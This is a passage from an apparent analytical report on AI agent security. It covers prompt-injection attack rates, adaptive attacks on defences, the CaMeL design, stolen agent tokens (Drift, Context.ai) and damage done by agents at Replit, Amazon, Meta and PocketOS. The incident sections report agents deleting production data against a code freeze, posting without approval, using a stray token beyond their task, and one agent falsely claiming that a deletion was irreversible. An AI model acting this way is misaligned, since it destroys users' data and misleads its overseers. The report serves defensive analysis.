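The formula predicts too many successes in every row. Rounding could explain the difference for Fable 5.1, but not for Sol. The likely reason is that a model is more vulnerable in some scenarios than in others. If 5 per cent of attempts succeed against a hypothetical model in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the other nine, its average rate is 0.5 per cent, as before. But 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and 500 attempts have hardly any more. In the test on operating a computer screen, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded against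 Opus 5, all in the same scenario. If the successes had fallen at random across the 14 scenarios, the odds against that would have been about 38,000 to one.

A company may therefore be safer than the formula implies if its agent does the kind of work the model handles well, but it is much less safe than the average suggests if its agent is in the weak tenth. A security team can find out which applies only by attacking its own agents, with their real tools and realistic data.

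Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each refusal raises *p* as the attempts go on. In the stronger version of Shade, training raised the success rate against the same model and scenarios from 9.26 to 56.87 per cent. If an attacker instead sends the same email to a thousand employees whose assistants all use the same model, the attempts will mostly succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is then lower than the formula suggests, but a success could expose hundreds of mailboxes at once.

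Attackers who study a defence can usually beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

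### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Another approach is to design the system so that an attacker who deceives the model, as some will, can do little harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the user's instructions from everything else the agent reads, and it tracks where each piece of data may go. With the invoice agent from earlier, it would work roughly as follows.

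1. A clerk asks the agent to answer a supplier's query. One model sees this request but never the supplier's email. It writes a short program: open the email, find the invoice number, look up that invoice, and send its status to the supplier's address on file.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the invoice number. It has no tools, so it cannot query the database or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It attaches a record to each piece of data, stating where the data came from and who may see it.
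4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the company's rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person to approve it.

A stranger's email asking for the whole supplier list would reach only the second model, which cannot add a step to the program. At worst, that model would return the wrong invoice number. If the rules are right, the stranger can't get the list however the email is worded or however many times they try, which no classifier can guarantee.

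CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with this protection, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent would otherwise have finished. The losses are likely to be greatest where the agent's next step depends on something it hasn't yet read, for example when a manager asks it to do whatever a customer's email requests. CaMeL also can't check whether content is true. A forged invoice can still supply a false bank account number, although CaMeL tracks that the number came from an email, and a rule could forbid payment to it.

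Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is simpler and asks less of developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as an approval step. The rule counts changes as well as outgoing messages, so unlike Willison's three conditions, it covers tampering with payment records. It is still only a rough guide, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things passes if its data isn't sensitive, yet it could delete a public web page or place a large unwanted order.

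The invoice agent has all three properties. Splitting it into two sessions, one to read mail and one to query the database, would technically comply with the rule. But this would help little if the first session passed free text to the second, because that text could contain the stranger's instructions. Passing on only an invoice number in a fixed format would be much safer, and is close to what CaMeL does.

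Both designs suit agents that call well-defined tools better than agents that operate a screen. A screen-operating agent has to look at the page to know where to click, and the page may contain an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by Foerster and colleagues, adapts the idea to such agents. Before the agent sees anything untrusted, a planning model writes out the whole task, with alternative branches for what the screen might show. The agent can then follow only those branches. Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker can still alter the page to push the agent down the wrong branch, so the design needs further protection. On OSWorld, a standard test of computer tasks, it kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. That is a much larger loss than CaMeL's, and screen-operating agents need protection most. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts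 succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1 per cent of screen-operating scenarios, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and none in other tool use.

### Who would have to supply the rules

CaMeL's protection depends on records of who may see what, which the software can't generate itself. In the invoice example, the data team must decide that a supplier's account number may go only to that supplier. IT must change the database connector so that it returns one supplier's record, marked with its owner, instead of the full list for any query. The security team can run the software that enforces the rules and monitor what it refuses, but if the data is unlabelled, the team would have to block nearly everything or allow nearly everything.

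Existing file permissions could fill part of the gap because they already set who may read a document, but the software would then inherit any permissions that are too broad.

A security team working alone can hold the invoice agent's outgoing email for approval or block it altogether, even without data labels, but either measure would lose much of the time the agent was meant to save. Security therefore needs the other teams mainly so that it can block dangerous flows of data while leaving the useful ones open.

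### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Many people would rather wait for the models to improve, and recent test results give them good reasons. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), was more excited by Opus 5's resistance to prompt injection than by any of its other test scores. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Two months later, in September, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1, down from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

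The improvement in screen-operating agents may be the most striking. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts broke through Claude Opus 4.6, running without safeguards, in 78.6 per cent of cases, which matches 11 of 14 scenarios. By September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14. The two tests may not have used the same attacker, but a drop this large in seven months is hard to dismiss.

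If failure rates kept falling for another year or two, ordinary criminals might find prompt injection too much trouble, at least against the best models. Moving from a model that fails 20 per cent of the time within 15 attempts to one that fails 1 per cent of the time would protect a company more than most reorganisations could. Its security team might then need help only from whoever approves the budget, which would weaken the case for closer cooperation between teams.

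But the same September figures include a stronger attacker that breached 38 of 40 coding scenarios without the filter and 36 with it. Newer and more capable models were not always safer. Without the filter, 19.47 per cent of that attacker's attempts succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 90.93 per cent against Opus 5. Some of this gap arose because the safeguard that hands requests to an older model affected Opus 5 but not Sonnet 5. Companies also run agents on many models, often chosen for price, and most of the models from other developers in Gray Swan's benchmark still failed at least 24 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

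Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. "Impossible" may be too strong, because a future kind of model could separate instructions from data in a way current ones do not. But his description fits the numbers well for the agents that companies run now. OpenAI has also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

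How much this matters depends on what the agent can reach. For an agent that summarises public web pages without access to company data, a resistant model with its filters on is probably enough, and the security team can arrange that alone. But one successful attack on the invoice agent could expose every supplier, so releasing one supplier's record at a time would be worthwhile even with a better model.

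## Access tokens stolen from the Salesloft Drift chat agent

In August 2025, thieves took data from many companies by logging in with access tokens they had stolen from an AI chat agent. Even a language model that ignored every planted instruction would not have stopped them.

Drift was a chatbot that the software firm Salesloft sold for use on company websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their sales, contacts and support requests. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They copied code and searched it for keys. Then they entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

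*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the case (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the Salesforce thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The number of organisations actually affected is probably between the two, since many companies never comment on such incidents.

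The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its case. The company used Drift to let visitors to its website contact it.

| Date in 2025 | What happened at Cloudflare |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The thieves log in to its Salesforce system with a stolen Drift credential |
| 13–16 August | They study how the system stores support cases, how many there are and how much data they can request at once |
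| 17 August | They export the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare about the theft |
| 2 September | Cloudflare tells its affected customers |

Although Cloudflare has its own threat research team, it learned of the intrusion from its suppliers, 11 days after the attacker's first login. It told its customers 10 days later.

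### Why a stolen token passes the login check

Connecting Drift to Salesforce took an administrator a few clicks:

1. The administrator opened Drift's settings and chose to connect a Salesforce account.
2. Salesforce asked the administrator to log in and to authorise the connection.
3. Salesforce issued Drift an access token, to present with each request, and a refresh token, to obtain a new access token when the old one expired.
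4. Drift stored the tokens so that it could keep working after the administrator had logged out.

A token's scope is what it permits, such as reading contacts or changing any record the administrator can change. Its lifetime is how long it stays valid. Access tokens often last only minutes or hours, but a refresh token may last until someone revokes it. The thieves took both kinds from Drift, so short-lived access tokens alone would have given customers little protection.

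When a request arrives, Salesforce checks that the token is genuine, still valid and permits the requested action. It doesn't require the password or second login factor, because the administrator supplied those when connecting Drift. Most such tokens work for whoever holds them, so the thieves' requests passed the same check as Drift's.

Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of internet addresses. The thieves reached Cloudflare from rented servers that were not on the list, so a customer who had restricted the token to the listed addresses would probably have blocked these logins. But the thieves had been inside Drift's own cloud systems, and might have been able to send requests from there.

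Shorter token lifetimes would have helped in some circumstances. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. The thieves had waited about 4.5 days between their first login and the export. If Cloudflare had already been doing this, starting on a random day, the chance of a replacement falling in that gap would have been about 65 per cent (4.54 ÷ 7). With replacement every 90 days, it would have been about 5 per cent. These figures assume that the thieves could not collect the new token from Drift. The thieves could also have moved faster, and no practical lifetime is short enough to stop a three-minute export, though a narrower scope limits what such an export can take.

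### Why the thieves searched support cases for keys

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the thieves' main aim was to collect credentials. After exporting the records, the thieves searched them for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large databases. Support cases are a good place to look because a customer with a technical fault might paste a log or a key into the message, even though Cloudflare didn't ask customers to send it secrets. Amazon's long-term keys all begin with the same four letters, so finding them takes one search.

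One company's support records can therefore give a thief access to its customers' systems. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce system, the thieves tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to one of its customers, but it was no longer valid. Cloudflare couldn't say where the thieves got the token, but suggested they might have found it in another Drift user's records.

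This meant the clean-up involved much more than cancelling Drift's tokens. Cloudflare wrote programs to search the stolen text, found 104 of its own tokens and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. It also disconnected every outside service from Salesforce and reconnected each with new secrets. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with fixed keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

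The early warnings were also too narrow. Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read a very small number of mailboxes. The software company Elastic had received no notice that it was affected, but checked anyway. It found that its Salesforce system was untouched and that one email account had been exposed through Drift.

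### Whether this was an agent risk at all

A sceptic could call this an ordinary theft from a supplier. The thieves could have done the same to a newsletter service that stored its customers' tokens, and neither Google nor Salesloft says that Drift's language model played any part. Drift was closer to a chatbot than an agent that plans its own work. Salesloft listed its "AI Agents" separately and reported that they were unaffected.

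A survey by the security company SpyCloud (2026) also suggests that the problem is wider than agents. Compromised non-human identities were attackers' main way in, at 31 per cent, against 17 per cent for phishing and similar deception. But the non-human category combines agents with service accounts, keys and tokens of every kind, and SpyCloud sells protection against this type of theft.

Against the sceptic, one can argue that agents make such thefts more damaging. An agent becomes more useful with each system it can reach, and it often has to work while its user is away. Its supplier therefore tends to hold broad, long-lasting tokens for several systems, whereas a newsletter service needs little more than a mailing list. Drift partly fits this description because customers could connect it to Salesforce, email and the messaging service Slack. But sales software had similar reach before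 people called it an agent, so Drift alone is weak evidence for the argument. A breach in 2026 is better evidence.

### Context.ai and Vercel in 2026

In June 2025 Context.ai released an office suite in which AI agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Forrester's *Game Over For Trust*, a Context.ai employee later downloaded a cheat for the online game Roblox that contained password-stealing malware. Trend Micro dates the infection to about February 2026.

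Context.ai found intruders in its cloud systems in March, hired investigators and shut the systems down. In its *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), published on 19 April, it said it had since learned that the intruders had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down the servers could not cancel copied tokens, so someone had to revoke them.

One token belonged to an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but the employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems that held customers' environment variables (Vercel, 2026). These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include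 database passwords and keys.

Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. The attacker could read the variables that customers had not marked. As in the Drift case, one company's stored data contained credentials for other companies' systems. Vercel warned customers that deleting their projects would not be enough, because a stolen key might still work elsewhere. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after its first bulletin.

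Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* accurately calls this a double supply chain attack, because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. Again, nobody deceived a model, but the access existed because the product's agents were supposed to act across a user's applications. An employee who wants an assistant to do general office work has an obvious reason to click "Allow All". The sceptic is right that the method of theft was ordinary, but the amount a thief can take from one supplier seems to grow as companies adopt agents.

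### Credentials that agents hold and pass on

Companies still often give agents credentials that would be valuable to a thief. CIO Influence's *New Survey from Cloud Security Alliance, Strata Identity* reports on 285 IT and security professionals surveyed in September and October 2025. Forty-four per cent used or planned to use fixed keys for agents, and 43 per cent a username and password. Only 28 per cent could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system across all their environments. Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

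A larger survey by the software company Postman, summarised in Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, covered nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. It found that about three in ten organisations with agents in production let those agents share credentials with other programs. If a shared credential leaks, the company can't cancel the agent's access without also cutting off the other programs, which gives it a reason to delay.

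The same worry discourages routine replacement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 500 security professionals by the training organisation SANS, in which 92 per cent of organisations failed to replace machine credentials every 90 days for fear of breaking something. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that nobody uses any more but that still have their credentials and access to company systems.

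Agents also pass access to one another. An agent may start a second one, a sub-agent, to do part of its task. The easiest method is to hand over its own token, but the sub-agent can then do everything the first agent can, and there is another copy of the token to steal. A safer method is to exchange the token for a new one with a narrower scope. If R_k is the set of rights that the *k*-th agent in a chain holds, and T_{k+1} is the set that the next agent's task requires, the next agent should receive

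R_{k+1} = R_k ∩ T_{k+1},

that is, only the rights that appear in both sets. Rights can then shrink along the chain but never grow. Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read invoice numbers from emails. Under this rule, the sub-agent can open the mailbox but can't query the supplier records or send anything. If it inherits the whole token, a stranger's email can use it to steal the supplier list.

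The new token should also expire no later than the original, and revoking the original should cancel every token derived from it. Otherwise, sub-agents could keep working after someone has stopped the agent that started them.

The formula is simple, but T is as hard to list in advance for a sub-agent as for any other agent. In Zorz's (2026) interview, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott of the data company Immuta points out that an agent may serve several employees with different permissions and then create another agent. The company then has to make access decisions that nobody foresaw when it deployed the first agent. Scott would trust agents less than the people they work for and end each agent's permissions when its task ends. Few companies seem ready for this. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber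 humans 109 to 1*, a 2026 survey by Palo Alto Networks found that most organisations could explain what their agents were for, but far fewer could define when permissions ended or which systems could inherit them.

### Purchasing, token settings and the contents of the records

The first control was the decision to connect Drift to Salesforce. A sales or marketing team usually requests such a tool, and the CIO's staff approve the connection. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. It still had to replace every secret related to Drift and ask its other suppliers whether they were affected. Vercel had no purchase to review, so the equivalent control was the setting that let an employee give an outside application broad access to a work account.

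IT and security shared responsibility for the second control, the token's scope and expiry. IT could have given Drift a restricted account, and security could have required limits on which IP addresses could use the token and an alert for large exports. A chatbot that helps visitors get in touch might need to look up a contact or an open case, but it seems unlikely to need to export every support case at once. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to every outside application and never to connect a supplier through an administrator's account.

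A single department could have prevented most of the loss with either control. An IT department could also have stopped the Vercel attack by blocking unapproved applications. These breaches therefore fit Goel and Tabata's emphasis on excessive permissions and poor access management better than they fit the claim about combinations.

The third control was knowledge of what the records contained. The data team is normally responsible for this, but support staff were most likely to know that customers pasted keys into their messages. The sales database stores a support case as an ordinary customer record, so an administrator approving Drift would have had little reason to expect it to contain passwords. If someone had told IT and security about the keys, IT would have had a reason to narrow the token's access, and security could have searched the cases for keys and removed them. Cloudflare built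 software for such a search in late August, after the thieves had taken the records.

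## Damage without an attacker at Replit, Amazon and Meta

An agent can also do serious harm when nobody is attacking it, because the model may choose a destructive action while trying to finish an ordinary task. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 such cases. The count is weak evidence of how often this happens, since nobody knows how many tasks agents finished without trouble. The individual cases are more useful because they show which controls were missing.

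### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit is a service for building and running software in a web browser, with a coding agent that does most of the work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. After nine days of working with the agent, he told it to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He returned to find that the agent had erased the database. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database was live, and Dhaka Stream reports that it held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

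The agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone, which was false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and Replit recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that reverses database changes. If Lemkin had acted on the agent's answer and started again from nothing, the false answer would have done more harm than the deletion. A model produces a statement about backups the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the agent loop forces it to check the backup system first. After an accident, the customer should therefore ask the provider or look at the backups directly.

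The freeze was similarly weak because it was an instruction in the prompt, and the agent's credentials still let it delete records. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's permission to change the database until Lemkin restored it. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit's fixes included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. Both help even when the model doesn't follow an instruction.

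### Two accounts of the Amazon outage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 that involved Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, for its February 2026 article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon coding tool.

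Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It added that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". The two statements are consistent only if "affected AWS" means that customers noticed.

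Amazon and its employees agree on more than their dispute suggests. Kiro was involved, and Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. Neither side says whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action, but one AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention".

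The remaining dispute is over what counts as the cause. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage, and permissions are easier to fix than a model's judgement. But Amazon goes too far in calling Kiro's involvement a coincidence. As Gizmodo says, a person could have made the same error, but in this case an agent did. An experienced engineer with the same permissions might well have hesitated to delete a live environment to fix a fault in it. Excessive permissions are more dangerous when the holder works fast and is bad at judging what a deletion will break.

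There are reasons to treat both sources with caution. Amazon sells Kiro and wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of that push. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates for others to check.

Later events at Amazon's retail business somewhat weaken the company's position. In March 2026 Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI. According to Fortune (2026), someone deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Amazon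 would have little reason to require senior approval specifically for AI-assisted changes if it considered AI irrelevant to its outages.

### Meta's agent and the advice on the forum

In March 2026 The Information reported on an incident at Meta that began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The agent did not delete anything or change any system itself, but its advice was wrong. An engineer who followed it made a large volume of sensitive company and user data visible to staff who were not authorised to see it.

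The exposure lasted about two hours, according to Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026). Meta classified it as a "Sev 1", which The Daily Perspective's *Meta's AI agent went rogue, exposing internal data to unauthorised engineers* (2026) describes as the company's second-highest severity level. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". That may be true, since people can have access to data without misusing it, but outsiders cannot check.

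This case is awkward for anyone who relies on human approval, because the agent skipped an approval step when it posted the answer, but a person carried out the step that exposed the data. A rule requiring approval only for deletions and changes to systems would not have covered the forum post. A check on the exposure itself would have been more useful, for example one that holds any change giving many more employees access to sensitive data until the person responsible for that data agrees. Such a check works equally well when the bad advice comes from a colleague or a website, but it depends on the data team having marked the data as sensitive.

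### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-documented case is from a much smaller company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, described the accident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and its cloud provider, Railway, did so in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

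On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The accident then took four steps:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, and the model chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
2. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
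3. The agent sent Railway a deletion command with this token. Railway checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.
4. The volume contained the production database. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest, but it later recovered all the data.

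Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises treating details from the chatbot skeptically. A model asked to explain a mistake writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe how it produced the command, so the command itself and the token's permissions are much better evidence.

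### Four controls that limit the damage

Separating test systems from production is the most basic protection. The test system gets its own database, so a wrong command there destroys only data the company can replace. But a separate test environment isn't enough if an agent can still reach production from it. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there found a token that also worked in production. Naming a database "production" also helps only if the model notices the name. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

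The separation between test and production therefore has to extend to credentials. An agent working on a test system should hold a token that production rejects, so that its requests to production fail even if the model mistakes production for the test system. This applies least privilege to whole environments, so the company only has to know which environment the task belongs to.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have done this. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full control. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token, and the easiest route produced one with access to the whole account. A narrower token might not have solved the problem, though, because managing domains for a live service probably requires some access to production. PocketOS would also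 have had to use a token that could change domains but not delete storage, or keep the token where the agent couldn't read it. A company that restricts the token it gives an agent should also search the agent's working folders for tokens that other people left there.

An approval step covers actions that the agent's credentials allow. When an agent requests a deletion, for example, the target system could put the request on hold while ordinary software, not the model, compiles the facts the approver needs: which environment the volume belongs to, which services use it, how many records it holds and when someone last tested a backup. A second person would then read this and confirm through a channel the agent can't use. Crane asks for this last condition because an agent that can type a confirmation could otherwise approve its own request. The hold also has to be in the target system. Cursor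 advertised protection against destructive commands, and PocketOS had written its own safety rules for the agent, but Railway's interface still accepted the command.

If all of this fails, the company needs backups that can't be deleted with the same credentials as the original data. The credentials that could delete PocketOS's data could also delete its visible backups, but not the separate copies that Railway kept at another site for disasters. Railway has since changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours, during which the customer can reverse it. This would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The delay would help less if an agent deleted a table that nobody opened until the end of the month.

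Someone also has to test the backups. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent with access to a production server had reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television competition. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI, much as Amazon had. The claim that an agent deleted the season comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, but the failed backup would have done just as much harm if an employee had deleted the files by mistake.

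| Control | Where it was missing or too weak | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Replit | IT |
| Credentials limited to one environment | PocketOS, and probably Amazon | IT, to rules that security sets |
| Approval by a second person | Amazon, PocketOS | IT, with the owner of the system |
| Approval before wider access to sensitive data | Meta | Data and security |
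| Backups out of the agent's reach | PocketOS, in the backups it could see | IT, with the data team deciding how much loss is tolerable |

IT appears in nearly every row. A competent IT department could have prevented most of this damage largely on its own, so these cases only modestly support the idea that agents require closer cooperation. The PocketOS case fits the claim that harm comes from combinations of problems. The stray token, its overly broad permissions, the immediate deletion and the badly placed backups each contributed, and no one person knew about all of them. But the people who knew worked for a customer and its supplier, not for different departments of one company.

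### Why hundreds of approvals a day protect very little

Approval may be the most tempting of these controls for companies to rely on, because it doesn't require them to redesign their systems. But it works well only when there are few requests.

Suppose an engineer can spend an hour a day on an agent's requests, and that a proper check takes three minutes. The engineer can then check 20 requests. If the agent makes *n* requests and the engineer has no way to tell in advance which are dangerous, the chance that a given dangerous request receives a proper check is

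min(1, 20/n).

Suppose an engineer has time to check 20 requests a day. If 400 arrive, the engineer can check only 5 per cent of them and approves the other 380 after a glance or without looking. Whatever the daily limit, the share checked falls as requests rise above it.

The habit of approving requests makes the problem worse. An engineer who gets 400 requests a day handles about 100,000 in a working year. If one in 100,000 would destroy something important, the engineer will on average spend a year approving harmless requests before it appears, and "approve" will have been the right answer every time. A tool that asks permission for every action, as Kiro does by default, also gives busy people a reason to turn off the prompts or grant broad permission in advance.

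A similar problem arose with software repairs in November 2026, when AI tools were finding security flaws faster than companies could test the fixes. Botched fixes contributed to outages at large American banks and the National Security Agency, without any rogue agent or coordinated attack. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Amit Shah of the software company InstaLILY AI, who says that the person approving a fix sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, but still considers the disruption worth accepting because attackers can exploit a known flaw while the company is testing. More careful approval therefore carries its own risk, which can be serious for security fixes.

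The best remedy is for the agent to ask for approval less often. In the example, IT could let the agent do anything reversible in the test system without asking, and block any action it never needs. If that left ten irreversible production changes a day, the engineer could check them all in half an hour. However, deciding which changes are irreversible takes some knowledge of the data. An administrator can see that deleting a volume is dangerous, but the data team is more likely to know that overwriting one column of supplier records destroys the only copy of bank details that clerks confirmed by telephone.

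### Outage, data exposure or security incident

Companies often sort incidents by their visible effects. IT operations restores a service that has stopped. If the wrong people can see personal data, a data or privacy team works out whose data it was and whether the company must notify anyone. Security handles suspected intrusions, preserving evidence and cutting off access. Amazon reviewed the Kiro interruption through its Correction of Error process for learning from operational mistakes, while Meta's incident set off a security alert. In both cases an agent had acted without a second person's approval, but a company that had both incidents might record them in different places and never notice the similarity.

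The visible effect of an incident can also lead staff to call the wrong team. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, described an attack in which AI agents stole data from an unnamed company and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. In Kennedy's account, summarised in Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, and then staff saw what looked like an outage.

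Such a division of work can also delay stopping an agent when there is no attacker. Suppose the company also lets the invoice agent tidy the supplier database, and at nine in the morning it deletes 2,000 records that it has mistaken for duplicates. Clerks report errors at 9:20. IT operations treats this as a database fault, restores last night's backup by eleven, and closes the incident because the service works again. But the agent still has its credentials and instructions, and at noon it deletes the same records.

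Suspending the agent's account at 9:25 would have prevented the second deletion. But in this company the security team manages agent accounts, and nobody has told it about what looks like a database fault. Nobody has told the data team either, though it could have identified which supplier details clerks had changed since the backup. Crane faced a real version of this problem after PocketOS restored its old backup. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

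A company can shorten these delays with little effort. At the start of any outage, its operations team could check whether an agent had recently changed the affected system. The team could also have authority to suspend that agent before establishing whether the cause was an attack, a fault or a mistake. This only works if the agent has its own identity in the logs. Amazon employees said the tools there had the same permissions as the engineers using them. An operator might therefore have had to suspend the engineer's access as well, possibly while that engineer was trying to repair the damage.

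## OpenClaw and agents that employees install themselves

An operations team can suspend an agent only if it knows the agent exists. Finding agents became harder in early 2026, because employees could install a capable one themselves, for free and in a few minutes. The best known is OpenClaw. An agent that employees run on company data without IT or security knowing is an unapproved agent, often called a shadow agent.

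### What OpenClaw can reach

Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. Early users knew it as Clawdbot and then Moltbot. By 26 August 2026, about 388,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it with a star, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). It runs on a laptop, a small home computer or a rented server. The user connects it to a language model and to chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack or Teams, and gives it tasks by message.

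OpenClaw also works when nobody is writing to it. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, which might include answering email (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). It keeps its instructions and memory in text files that the agent can edit. On a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on that machine.

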